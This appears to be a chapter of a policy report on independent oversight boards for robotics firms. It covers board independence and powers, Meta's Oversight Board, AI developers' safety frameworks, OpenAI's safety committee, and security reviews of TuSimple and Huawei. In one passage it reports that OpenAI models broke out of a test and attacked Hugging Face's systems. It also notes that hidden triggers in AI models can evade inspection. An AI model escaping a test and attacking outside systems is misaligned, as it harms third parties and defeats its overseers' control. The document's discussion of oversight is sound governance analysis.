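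For the most sensitive material, such as source code, the firm can offer secure inspection. Members read the files on the firm's premises, on its computers, and take no copies. If two members spent two days there each quarter, the inspections would take 16 working days of their time a year, plus travel and the time of the engineers who assist them. Members couldn't run the files through their own software, so they might miss an error that an independent analysis would find. The firm could reduce this problem by letting an outside specialist install analysis tools on the secure computer.

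A board can answer most safety questions without access to trade secrets. For example, it can learn how hard a robot arm hits, or how often a robot falls, without seeing the code that controls the movement. A firm that withholds force test results as trade secrets should have to explain what a competitor could learn from them.

### Legal liability

The firm's lawyers may also advise managers to tell the board less, or advise the board to write less down. If a board warns in writing that a robot is dangerous and the robot then injures someone, the victim's lawyers can use the warning to show that the firm knew about the danger.

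The objection has some force, because a firm may have good grounds for rejecting a warning and still find it hard to explain them to a jury. It could ask its lawyers to commission the board's reviews, which may keep some of the documents out of court. However, the lawyers, whose duty is to protect the firm, would then control what the members see and publish. This would seriously weaken the independence that the board exists to provide. A simpler remedy is for managers to answer each warning in writing, with their reasons and any tests they ran. That takes staff time, and it helps in court only if the reasons are good.

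Keeping quiet carries legal risks as well. Cruise did not cause the first collision, and prosecutors pursued it over its report rather than the crash. The European Union's new product liability directive lets courts presume a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. A robot maker with poor records could therefore lose a case it would otherwise have won.

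### Independent logging

Even honest managers can share only what the firm's systems record, and managers who control the records could alter or delete them. One remedy is a separate device that logs the robot's behavior and sends the data to an outside company. It might record forces, speeds, emergency stops, the software version and whether a person was in control. The board could then check the firm's incident reports without relying on the firm's database.

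*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, sets out eleven requirements for such a monitor, each with a test that an outside party can carry out. It also derives three limits. The monitor reacts too slowly to help stop a robot, so it can document a collision but not prevent one. The smallest deviation it can detect depends on how well it is calibrated. Averaging more readings does not make smaller deviations detectable. For example, if a force sensor reads 10% too low, the average of a thousand readings will also be 10% too low.

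The third limit is more worrying for a board. If the monitor learns what is normal while the robot is still starting up, one of its checks can stop working without warning, and the record will look as though the robot passed. Members could guard against this by having someone occasionally stage a known fault, such as a blow to a padded target, and check whether it appears in the log.

The preprint offers no empirical validation, so nobody yet knows how well the design works on a real fleet. The device would add to the cost of every robot, and somebody would have to pay the company that stores the data. It would also create a new target for intruders. In homes, the log would need to work without storing video of bedrooms and children, but a record of forces alone may not show whether the robot hit a table or a child. A firm could keep a few seconds of video around each hard impact and delete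 the rest. The board would then have enough evidence to investigate a collision, but probably not a near miss in which the robot touched nothing.

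## Who appoints the board, and whether its decisions bind

A board could read every impact log and still fail to stop a dangerous robot from being released. Its members might keep quiet for fear of losing their seats, or managers might ship the robot over their objections. A board therefore needs members who can object without fear of removal, and enough power that managers can't ignore their objections.

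### Four tests of independence

Board members are independent if they can decide against the firm's managers without losing anything. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but they can ask who appoints the members, who pays them, who can remove them, and what other ties they have to the firm.

Axon's directors chose the first members of its ethics board, including several people who were sceptical of the police. A firm that regrets appointing critics can choose friendlier people when seats fall vacant. Letting the board choose its own new members prevents this, though they may then favour people who think as they do. A robotics firm could let outside groups, such as a warehouse workers' union or an association of hospitals, fill one or two seats.

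A poor choice of members can also end a board. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI and shut it down about a week later. Its members included the president of a right-wing think tank and the chief executive of a drone company, and the appointments led to petitions inside Google.

Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting attended, or $15,000 in a year with two meetings. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure salaries. Who controls the money matters more when members earn more, because most law professors could do without $15,000 but would find a six-figure salary harder to give up.

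Paying in advance reduces this problem and need not cost much. If a robotics firm paid seven members $30,000 each and gave them $200,000 for outside tests, the board would cost $410,000 a year, or about $1.2 million for three years. That is less than 1% of Agility's operating loss in 2025. The firm could put the whole sum into an account that managers can't withdraw from. Paying members in shares would be worse than paying them in cash, because they would then profit from an early launch.

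Managers rarely need to dismiss a critic if they can let the critic's term run out. Members of Uber's board had two-year terms, while members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. Limiting members to a single term of five or six years would give them little to gain from pleasing the firm, but the board would also lose its good members. Staggered terms also help, because they slow the replacement of a majority. If nine members serve three-year terms and three seats fall vacant each year, a hostile chief executive who controlled the appointments would need two rounds, a year apart, to replace most of the board. Neither rule protects members if the firm can dissolve the board, so the charter should at least require the firm to give notice and publish its reasons for doing so.

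Other ties are harder to find. A professor's laboratory may use robots that the firm donated, and a retired regulator may hope for consulting work. Some ties make members too strict. An employee of a competitor, for example, benefits when the firm's launch is delayed. When a member discloses a tie, the other members learn that it exists, but not how far to discount that member's opinion. A stricter rule would forbid members to take other income from the firm, its suppliers or its competitors.

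### Experts with ties to the industry

Stricter rules on industry ties exclude more roboticists, because so many of them depend on the industry for work or research money. SCSP accepted such ties and filled its robotics commission mostly with people from companies and investment firms. Uber instead chose mostly experts in preventing crashes.

Board members without robotics experience may not notice that a laboratory tested a robot's arm at half its working speed. Members from the industry would probably notice, but they may have accepted similar shortcuts at their own companies.

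A minority of members with ties can change the result. If a board of seven needs four votes to stop a launch, and three members always vote to go ahead because of their ties, the other four must all vote to stop it. If each of those four recognises a real danger 70% of the time, independently of the others, the board stops a dangerous robot only 24% of the time (0.7<sup>4</sup>). If all seven judged the robot on its merits with the same accuracy, the board would stop it 87% of the time.

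The firm could instead let the three industry experts advise without voting. If stopping a launch took three of the four remaining votes, the board would stop the dangerous robot 65% of the time. The true figure might be higher, because good advice should make the four voters more accurate. But real members influence one another, and a confident expert with a conflict of interest could mislead all four at once. Hearing from two experts with different ties, such as one employed by a competitor and one by a supplier, would help.

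Boards can also recruit from related fields. An emergency doctor knows which blows cause lasting injury, and someone who has certified factory machinery knows how manufacturers make a test look better than it is. Neither needs to have built a humanoid, but they would still need a roboticist to explain what the machine might do outside the test.

### Five degrees of power

Take a humanoid due to start work in care homes on 1 October. In August, the board learns that the robot often fails to notice people lying on the floor. What happens next depends on the board's powers:

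| Power | What the board can do | Existing example | What managers can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Tell managers that the robot isn't ready | Uber's board | Ignore the advice without outsiders knowing |
| Publish | Tell the public as well | Axon's former board | Launch and accept the criticism |
| Require a written reply | Make managers give their reasons | Meta's Oversight Board, on its policy recommendations | Launch after giving poor reasons |
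| Delay | Hold back the launch for a fixed time or until the robot passes a test | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Ask the directors to overrule the board |
| Veto | Forbid the launch | Chinese ethics committees, on research projects | Change the robot and apply again |

Giving the board a right to a written reply takes little effort and is more useful than it looks, because some managers will decide that fixing a robot is easier than signing a statement explaining why it may enter care homes despite failing its tests.

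Giving the board a power to delay suits robotics firms because many disputes are about missing evidence. Sixty days would be enough to place padded dummies on the floors of several care homes and count how often the robot stops. However, if the board can extend the delay until it is satisfied, its power is close to a veto.

The rules must also cover what happens if the board doesn't answer. If a launch needs the board's approval, slow members can block it by doing nothing. If a launch goes ahead unless the board objects, managers benefit from sending the documents late. One remedy is to give the board 30 days to object, counted from when it has all the documents.

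A veto can also do harm. Care workers often hurt their backs lifting patients, and those injuries will continue if a board wrongly blocks a lifting robot. A board could reasonably need only a simple majority to delay a launch but two thirds to veto it.

These powers over launches do not affect robots already in service. If the board discovers a fault, it may need to act on a thousand machines, and switching them all off could leave patients without help they rely on. The board should therefore also be able to order milder measures, such as lowering the robots' speed, withdrawing the latest update or keeping the robots out of rooms where people sleep.

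### Why directors can usually overrule the board

The law normally puts a company's directors in charge of it. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, they run it unless its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. An outside board usually gets its powers from a document that the directors approved and can often amend. Because the directors owe duties to the company, they may also feel obliged to overrule an outside board's decision that they think would ruin it.

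Directors should sometimes be able to overrule an outside board, which might misread a test and block an update that prevents falls. But they could limit this power by agreeing to use it only with a two-thirds vote and published reasons. Four legal forms restrict directors more than such an agreement would.

A contract can oblige the firm to follow the board's decisions. If the firm breaches the contract, though, a court will usually award money instead of ordering the firm to obey, and the award is likely to be small because a board loses little money when a robot ships too early. The contract could set a sum in advance, such as $5 million to a fund for injured workers, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum they consider a penalty.

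A trust can hold money or shares that managers don't control. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, write that directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority. This avoids the problem of directors overruling an outside body, because the outside body chooses the directors. But Yoshino and Lemos point out that the trust's governing agreement isn't public, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders keep some power to override it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strong the trust would be in a dispute.

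A firm could also write the board's powers into its certificate of incorporation, which directors generally can't amend without a shareholder vote. This protection is strong in a company with many shareholders but weak in a start-up whose founder holds most of the votes.

Legislation gives a board the best protection from the firm, because neither directors nor shareholders can repeal it. China's rules on ethics review are an example, and governments concerned about security sometimes insist on approving certain directors. But a legislature can only require what it can define in general terms, and a law written for current factory robot arms may be poorly suited to the humanoid robots that follow.

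### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, which it pays several years in advance. The trust funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Meta appoints the trustees, who appoint the members. A committee of existing members proposes candidates.

The Oversight Board does much better than Axon's or Uber's boards on the tests of pay and removal, because Meta's managers don't pay its members directly or decide whether to renew their terms. Meta still has some influence, since it chooses the trustees and decides whether to add money when funds run low.

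The rulings of Meta's Oversight Board bind the company only on whether particular content stays up or comes down. Its policy recommendations are advisory. By July 2026 it had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, reported by its members Yoshino and Lemos, Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, though "in part" could cover very small changes.

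Meta's platforms carry far more posts than any board could judge. The Oversight Board's binding rulings on 200 cases leave almost everything else to Meta's policies, on which the board can only advise. A robotics firm makes far fewer important decisions, and one ruling on whether a humanoid may enter private homes could cover every robot of that model. Binding power over single cases would constrain a robot maker much more than it constrains Meta, so robot makers have more reason to resist it.

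A robotics board would also need to rule before the launch, when there is less evidence, because a later ruling couldn't undo an injury such as a crushed hand. Meta's board can rule afterwards because Meta can restore a post that it wrongly removed.

Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should have oversight boards that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. They want funding that the company can't take back, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and members from around the world. They would require the company to respond publicly to both binding decisions and recommendations. They also want the board to apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law, which their own board uses.

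Most of this would work in a robotics firm, although it was written for developers of advanced AI models. But human rights law offers little help in deciding how hard a robot's arm may hit. A robotics board would need limits on force, speed and stopping distance. The firm should publish these limits before the tests, and managers should not be able to relax them afterwards. Worldwide membership also matters less for a firm that sells to warehouses in two countries. Such a firm would do better to find members who have worked beside robots.

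### Twelve AI developers' frameworks

Outside boards with binding powers are rare even among developers of advanced AI, which have had more public attention than robot makers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies, meaning their published policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks from their AI models.

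Researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas, which are identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher made the initial governance scores, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The median governance score was 20%.

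On board-level oversight, the study names three companies:

- OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety and Security Committee.
- Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90%, because its board or a risk management committee makes the final decisions.
- Anthropic scored 25%, because its directors approve the safety policy and receive reports but have no designated risk committee.

The other nine scored 10% or less, including Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon, which all work on robots or the AI that controls them. Anthropic was the only company with a clear oversight body in addition to its board of directors. It consults this body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, on changes to its policy and sends it reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. In the version of the policy the study assessed, the chief executive and a designated safety officer still made the final decision on each model.

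These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company that ignored its own detailed framework would score higher than one with a good committee and a vague framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and note that xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation report it had promised. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third overall. That doesn't make the score wrong, but an oversight board should ask its members about ties of this kind.

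The study also found that companies can change the rules a board would apply. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, including the Responsibility and Safety Council, which worked on its robotics models. The next version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, though it explained its reasons at length. A board that enforces a company's own policy has little power if managers can rewrite the policy just before a difficult decision. Any change that weakens the policy should at least require the board's approval.

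### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In September 2024, OpenAI turned an existing safety committee into what it called an independent board committee. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that the committee can postpone a model's release until the model meets certain safety criteria. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, an entrepreneur and former Facebook executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general with cybersecurity expertise; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer.

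All four members were OpenAI directors, and heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questions how the committee could be independent. None of the four ran the company day to day, so the committee was independent in that sense. But directors share responsibility for the company's success, and they would have to delay the plans of colleagues they meet at every board meeting. Kolter also co-founded and advises Gray Swan AI, an AI safety and security company that might want AI developers as customers. As is often the problem with appointing experts, his expertise and his tie to the industry come from the same work.

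Because they are directors, the members also have advantages that members of Meta's Oversight Board lack. Directors normally have a right to see company records, and a board of directors can replace the chief executive. In principle, such a committee could stop the release of an AI model, whereas Meta's board can bind the company only on particular content.

OpenAI's safety framework describes these powers more cautiously. Passages that Stelling and colleagues quote make OpenAI's leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risks. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without it. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board of directors can reverse a decision. Under this wording, a release seems to go ahead unless the directors reverse the decision, so they need to learn of a problem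 in time.

The committee might have used its power on two occasions in 2026. One was in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). Overseeing a review after an attack is useful, but it doesn't use the committee's power to delay a release.

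In September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. Neither account mentions the committee.

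No public evidence shows that OpenAI's committee delayed a release in 2026. It may have asked for the delay in private, or managers may have held the model back because they expected the committee to object. They may also have decided without considering the committee. OpenAI could settle the matter without revealing secrets by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed each year and how many it delayed. A robotics firm could publish the same two numbers, along with how often its directors overruled the board.

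The July attack also fell outside any power that covers only releases, because the models were still in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face wrote about it several days later, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Robots can also hurt people long before they go on sale. The robot that allegedly punched a refrigerator at Figure was working near the company's employees. A robotics board should therefore be able to halt both launches and tests near people.

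### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Each company would also designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the controls and make sure the company fixes any problems, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

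The committee would go beyond what most of the signatories had described in their published frameworks. In the study of 12 frameworks, nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, scored 10% or less for board-level oversight. Some may have had such a committee without mentioning it.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide what makes a director independent. A company could meet the wording with directors who are large shareholders.

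Two months earlier, Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, had argued that voluntary practices can't replace enforceable standards when the companies making the decisions have the most to gain from moving quickly. The accord does little to address this concern, because a company that never set up the committee would face no penalty under it. It does allow that governments might later turn its steps into law, and shareholders and journalists can question companies about a public promise.

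The accord barely applies to robots. It covers companies that train and deploy "frontier models", the most advanced AI models, and none of its four commitments mentions robots or physical injuries. It lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats only as examples of risks, so Google could choose to include a model that controls robots. Boston Dynamics, Agility and Figure did not sign. Elon Musk signed for xAI but not for Tesla, which builds humanoid robots. Amazon did not sign either, though its founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting.

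Under the accord, the outside auditors report to the directors' committee as well as working with the company. A robotics firm could still copy this by having the laboratory that measures a robot's impact force send its results straight to the oversight board. Managers would then have no chance to soften the results first, and the firm would not have to pay for extra tests.

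## Boards meant to prevent hostile control of robots

A security board has to ask who besides the owner could control a robot, and who else receives its camera recordings. Laboratories that measure how hard a robot hits don't address these questions, because they assume that the robot is running the maker's software and obeying its owner. Governments have created boards to ask such questions about a driverless-truck company and about Huawei's telecoms equipment, but no comparable board is documented for a maker of humanoid robots.

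### How someone else gets control

Many robots stay connected to their maker so that its staff can diagnose faults, and staff can steer some of them remotely. An intruder who steals an employee's password may be able to do the same.

An intruder could also send the robot malicious software. Robots should accept an update only if it carries the maker's digital signature, which requires a secret key. This stops outsiders, but not a dishonest employee who can use the key or a government that orders the maker to use it. A single malicious update might give an attacker control of thousands of robots. A board could ask the firm to split the key between two departments, so that nobody can release an update alone. The extra step might delay an urgent repair by a few hours.

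A humanoid needs its cameras to find its way, so owners cannot simply switch off the sensors. The images may go abroad for innocent reasons, such as training the next AI model. Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells robot security, reported in 2025 that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent data to servers in China every five minutes without telling its owner. The data could help with maintenance, and the finding doesn't show that the Chinese government received any of it.

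Foreign owners may be able to get a company's plans and code without breaking in, because a large shareholder can often nominate directors, who can then ask for this material.

In September 2025, IEEE Spectrum reported that two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, had found a flaw that let someone nearby take complete control of several commercial robot models made by Unitree, including humanoids, through a wireless connection. An infected robot could infect others within range. The researchers said they had contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped answering in July. After the flaw became public, Unitree said it had completed most of the repairs and would release them soon. Nothing suggests that Unitree left the flaw on purpose. An oversight board with its own address for outside researchers could have learned of the flaw in May and asked the engineers for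 a repair date.

### TuSimple's security committee

TuSimple, a San Diego company with operations in China, developed driverless heavy trucks. When it went public in April 2021, Sun Dream, part of the Chinese internet company Sina, owned a fifth of its shares. That stake led to a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that checks foreign investments for security risks.

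The review ended in February 2022 with a National Security Agreement. FreightWaves' *US takes limited oversight of TuSimple as foreign investment probe ends* reports that TuSimple promised to limit access to certain data and adopt a technology control plan, which sets out who may receive which technology. It would also appoint a security officer and a security director, who would chair a new board security committee. The committee had to meet periodically and report to CFIUS. Two directors connected to Sun Dream would leave, and Sun Dream would neither nominate replacements nor buy more shares. TuSimple's chief legal officer told Bloomberg News that the restrictions would keep some information, including source code and algorithms, from the company's China division.

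This committee was stronger than the advisory boards at Uber and Axon in two ways: it reported to a government body that could penalise the company, and the government vetted its members. TuSimple (2023) announced in January 2023 that two more independent directors had joined after background checks and a "non-objection" from CFIUS. The chair, Michael Mosier, had been acting director of the Treasury's financial crimes unit and had worked at the Justice Department and the White House. He was well qualified to deal with a government, but none of these posts involved software or trucks.

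TuSimple published only a summary of the agreement, and the summary doesn't specify whether the committee's members could search the records of who had downloaded source code, or whether they could block a transfer. As directors, they could normally have asked for company records, but only for those they knew about.

The committee's first year went badly. Mo Chen, one of TuSimple's founders, had started a second company, Hydron, in 2021 to make hydrogen-powered trucks suitable for driverless systems. The China Project (2023) reports that Hydron was based in California and registered in Hong Kong, mainland China and Delaware. In October 2022 TuSimple's directors dismissed the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou. They told investors that an internal inquiry had found staff working for Hydron during TuSimple's working hours in 2021, and that TuSimple had shared confidential information with Hydron.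 Less than two weeks later the founders, who controlled most of the votes, removed the independent directors. Chen, who had stepped down in March, returned as chairman.

TuSimple later settled with CFIUS over the events of 2022. According to Self Drive News, a trade site, the settlement concerned temporary vacancies in key security positions and questions about the transfer of intellectual property, and TuSimple admitted no fault. The founders' purge probably caused at least some of the vacancies. Even when a government requires a company to have a security committee, shareholders with enough votes can leave it without members for a time.

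More serious allegations followed in May 2025, when the Republican senator Josh Hawley asked the Justice Department to investigate TuSimple. *Hawley Letter to AG Bondi on Export Violations* (Hawley, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that the company had shared data, source code and driving technology with Chinese state-linked entities in disregard of the agreement. Hawley asked whether protected information had gone to Hydron, the Chinese truck maker Foton or Foton's parent, BAIC, and he put the CFIUS settlement at $6 million. These are allegations, and Hawley himself wrote "if the reports about TuSimple are accurate". He also asked what the agreement covered, which suggests that even a senator could not find out from public sources.

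If the reports are right, the committee either didn't see the transfers or failed to stop them. Two changes to such an agreement would make both failures less likely. The system that stores the code could send its download records straight to the security director, so the director wouldn't depend on managers to report transfers. The control plan could also forbid all transfers abroad while the director's seat is empty, which would give founders who emptied the committee a strong reason to refill it quickly.

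### The board that examined Huawei's examiners

British phone networks already used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, and the government wanted to know whether it was safe. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, where staff with British security clearance examined its products and their source code. Huawei funded HCSEC, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2021 annual report confirms that the centre still belonged to a company in Huawei's group.

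Because Huawei was paying its own examiners, the British government set up an Oversight Board in 2014 to check on them. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, phone companies and Huawei. The members relied on the examiners' findings rather than reading the code themselves, and on a review of the examiners' technical competence and a yearly audit of their independence. They then advised the prime minister's National Security Adviser and published a report.

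The board's published opinion changed as the evidence did. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) concludes that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". For 2017–18, the board could give "only limited assurance" of this. According to Li and Soo of the South China Morning Post, it repeated the phrase in its 2019 report, which attributed the defects to poor engineering and ruled out interference by the Chinese state. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* describes a similar result in 2020, although the centre's technical work had improved and Ernst & Young's audit had raised no major concern about the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

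A finding of limited assurance can be a sign that inspection is working. The board attributed its 2018 doubts to problems the inspections had exposed. A weaker centre might have found less, and the board might have gone on reassuring the government. The board also deserves credit for publishing harsh conclusions about a company whose executives sat on it, whereas Uber's board published nothing.

But the board could not make Huawei repair its engineering, and it gave the same limited assurance in three reports in a row. It noted in its 2020 annual report that it had no direct say over Huawei's wider strategy or its business outside Britain, where the company wrote most of its software. In July 2020, after ten years of inspection, the government decided to ban Huawei's equipment from 5G networks and have it removed by the end of 2027. New American sanctions had forced the company to change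 its chip suppliers, and British officials thought they could no longer manage the risk.

### What robots would change

A test centre for robots could copy Britain's arrangement of cleared staff, access to source code, an outside audit and a published opinion. It would also face the same problem as the Huawei centre, whose staff had difficulty confirming that the code they read was the code running in the networks. Inspectors can check this by building the program from the source code themselves and comparing it with the one on the machine. A match shows that they inspected the right code, but if the maker's build process gives a slightly different result every time, as Huawei's sometimes did, the comparison fails even without tampering.

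Much of a modern robot's behaviour comes from an AI model, which is a file of perhaps billions of numbers. Inspectors can confirm that the robot has the right file, but they cannot tell by reading the numbers whether a certain spoken phrase or sign on a wall would make the robot do something dangerous. They would have to run many tests, and even then they might miss a well-hidden trigger.

Robots also change faster. If a maker released an update every week and a team needed four weeks to examine one, the team could examine only 13 of the year's 52 updates. By the time each result arrived, the maker would have released three or four newer versions. The centre could hold updates back until someone had checked them, but that would also delay fixes for known flaws. The centre would probably do better to examine a full version twice a year and, in between, only the parts that control movement,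 updates and remote access.

Britain had few phone companies, and some sat on the Oversight Board, so its warnings reached the people who could replace the equipment. Robots may end up with thousands of small businesses and households that never read an annual report. Robots also differ in what happens when they lose their connection. A phone network stops carrying calls, but a humanoid carrying a pot of soup still has to handle it safely. Security tests should therefore include cutting the connection during such tasks.

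### The Homeland Security board

The US Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board had a similar name but a very different job. The department announced it in April 2024 with 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Other members included the heads of an airline, an oil company and a defence manufacturer, as well as a state governor, a mayor, academics and civil rights leaders. No member ran a company that mainly made robots.

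The board's task was to advise the department and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport, on using AI safely. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, written with the board, that recommended responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators. The board had no laboratory and no right to see anyone's source code. It would also have been poorly suited to inspecting AI products, because many of its members were chief executives of the companies that made them.

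In January 2025, under President Trump, the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks. That appears to have ended the AI board too, after about nine months. An advisory board can end when the minister who wanted it leaves, whereas TuSimple's committee was based on a signed agreement that outlasted the people who negotiated it.

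### Three bills and a ban

Congress has not proposed a test centre for robots. Its recent bills on the subject mostly exclude machines because of where they come from. Two different texts use the name GUARD Act:

| Bill | What it would restrict | Role of inspection | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid ROBOT Act | Use of humanoids from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea by federal agencies and their contractors | Reviews foreign investment, not robots | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 and sent to committee |
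| American Security Robotics Act | Federal purchase, use and funding of ground robots from China and other "covered" nations | Only as part of an exemption | In committee, late August 2026 |
| GUARD Act (separate bill) | Authorisation of two- and four-legged robots from countries of concern | A security review within a year | In committee, early September 2026 |
| GUARD Act (in the defence bill) | Military purchases of humanoids from foreign adversaries | None | Passed by the House in July 2026; under negotiation in November |

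The Office of Senator Bill Cassidy (2025) presents the Humanoid ROBOT Act, a bill from Cassidy and Senator Chris Coons, as a way to keep Chinese robots out of American homes and workplaces. Its procurement ban would cover only the government and its contractors. The ban would begin 180 days after the bill became law, and the Defense Department could waive it for research or national security, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk's *Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025*.

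The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) is broader because it covers patrol robots and other mobile machines as well as humanoids. Agencies would have to stop buying them immediately and stop operating them after a year, when a ban on spending federal grants on them would also take effect. Many American laboratories use Unitree's robots, as Demaitre notes, so the grant ban would affect university researchers most. Four departments could claim exemptions for cybersecurity research, but the National Science Foundation could not, so a university team could not use a grant from the foundation to study a Chinese robot for flaws like the one Makris and Finisterre found. The bill was still in a House committee at the end of August, according to the tracker ModernAction.

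The separate *GUARD Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give a national security agency a year to decide whether the robots pose an unacceptable risk. If it decided they did, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would add them to its Covered List, and equipment on that list cannot get the authorisation that most electronic devices need for sale in the United States. If the agency found no such risk, other agencies would review the decision. If it made no decision in time, the FCC would have to list all the robots, so the agency could bring about a ban without examining any of them. Two of the bill's three sponsors, Obernolte and McClellan, also sponsored the National Commission on Robotics Act.

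On 28 July 2026, before Congress acted, the FCC added all new foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, after a group of government agencies found that they posed unacceptable risks. The category covers mobile ground robots, including humanoids, but not fixed factory arms or drones, which have their own entry on the list. Shops can still sell models the FCC has already authorised, owners can keep their robots, and federal purchases are unaffected (FCC, 2026). The bills on federal purchases would therefore still go beyond the FCC's action, while the separate GUARD Act would mainly write part of that action into law.

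"Foreign-made" robots include those from Japan or Germany, and also some assembled in the United States. A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026), a law firm's blog. A humanoid assembled in Texas with $20,000 worth of components, $8,000 of them from abroad, would count as foreign because its American share is 60%. Demaitre reports that American manufacturers such as Tesla rely on Chinese components for their humanoids, so some of their future models could also count as foreign.

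A maker can apply to the Pentagon for a "Conditional Approval". In the application, the maker must disclose who owns the company, where it manufactures and where its parts come from, and include a dated plan to move production to the United States. These disclosures are useful, but they would not reveal a flaw in a robot's wireless connection.

None of the bills had become law by the latest accounts. The version in the defence bill has the best chance, although Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called that bill's future uncertain in mid-November. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

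### The case for a ban

According to the Indian news agency IANS, Michael Robbins, head of the industry group Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that a hacked robot can expose data like a hacked laptop, but can also move and act inside a factory, hospital or military base. He put the Chinese share of humanoid shipments at around 90%, and argued that banning Chinese humanoids will become more expensive as more American firms depend on them.

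Robbins also warned about updates, which are the best reason to prefer a ban to inspection. A robot's maker can change it overnight after inspectors have approved it as harmless. Examining its current software cannot rule out that a government will one day order the maker to send a hostile update. His other claims need more caution. He told the subcommittee that connected systems "are known to be directing data directly back to the PRC", but data that reaches a company's server has not necessarily reached its government. American robot makers would also profit from a ban on their largest competitors.

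Inspection cannot reduce dependence on foreign suppliers either. If China stopped selling spare parts, American factories would run short of them even if their robots had no flaws. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) quotes the agencies' finding, which lists supply chains first and cybersecurity second.

### The Chinese objection

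Beijing accused the United States of protectionism as soon as the FCC announced its decision, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, had made the same complaint about the American Security Robotics Act. It quoted Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, who called the security concerns groundless and attributed the bill to anxiety about Chinese competition. He predicted that such restrictions would hold back American innovation more than Chinese innovation.

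The security concerns have some basis, since researchers have shown that outsiders could take over Unitree's robots. But the charge that the FCC's rule is protectionist also has some merit. A government worried only about Chinese spying would have little reason to list robots from Japan or to make approval depend on a plan to build factories in America.

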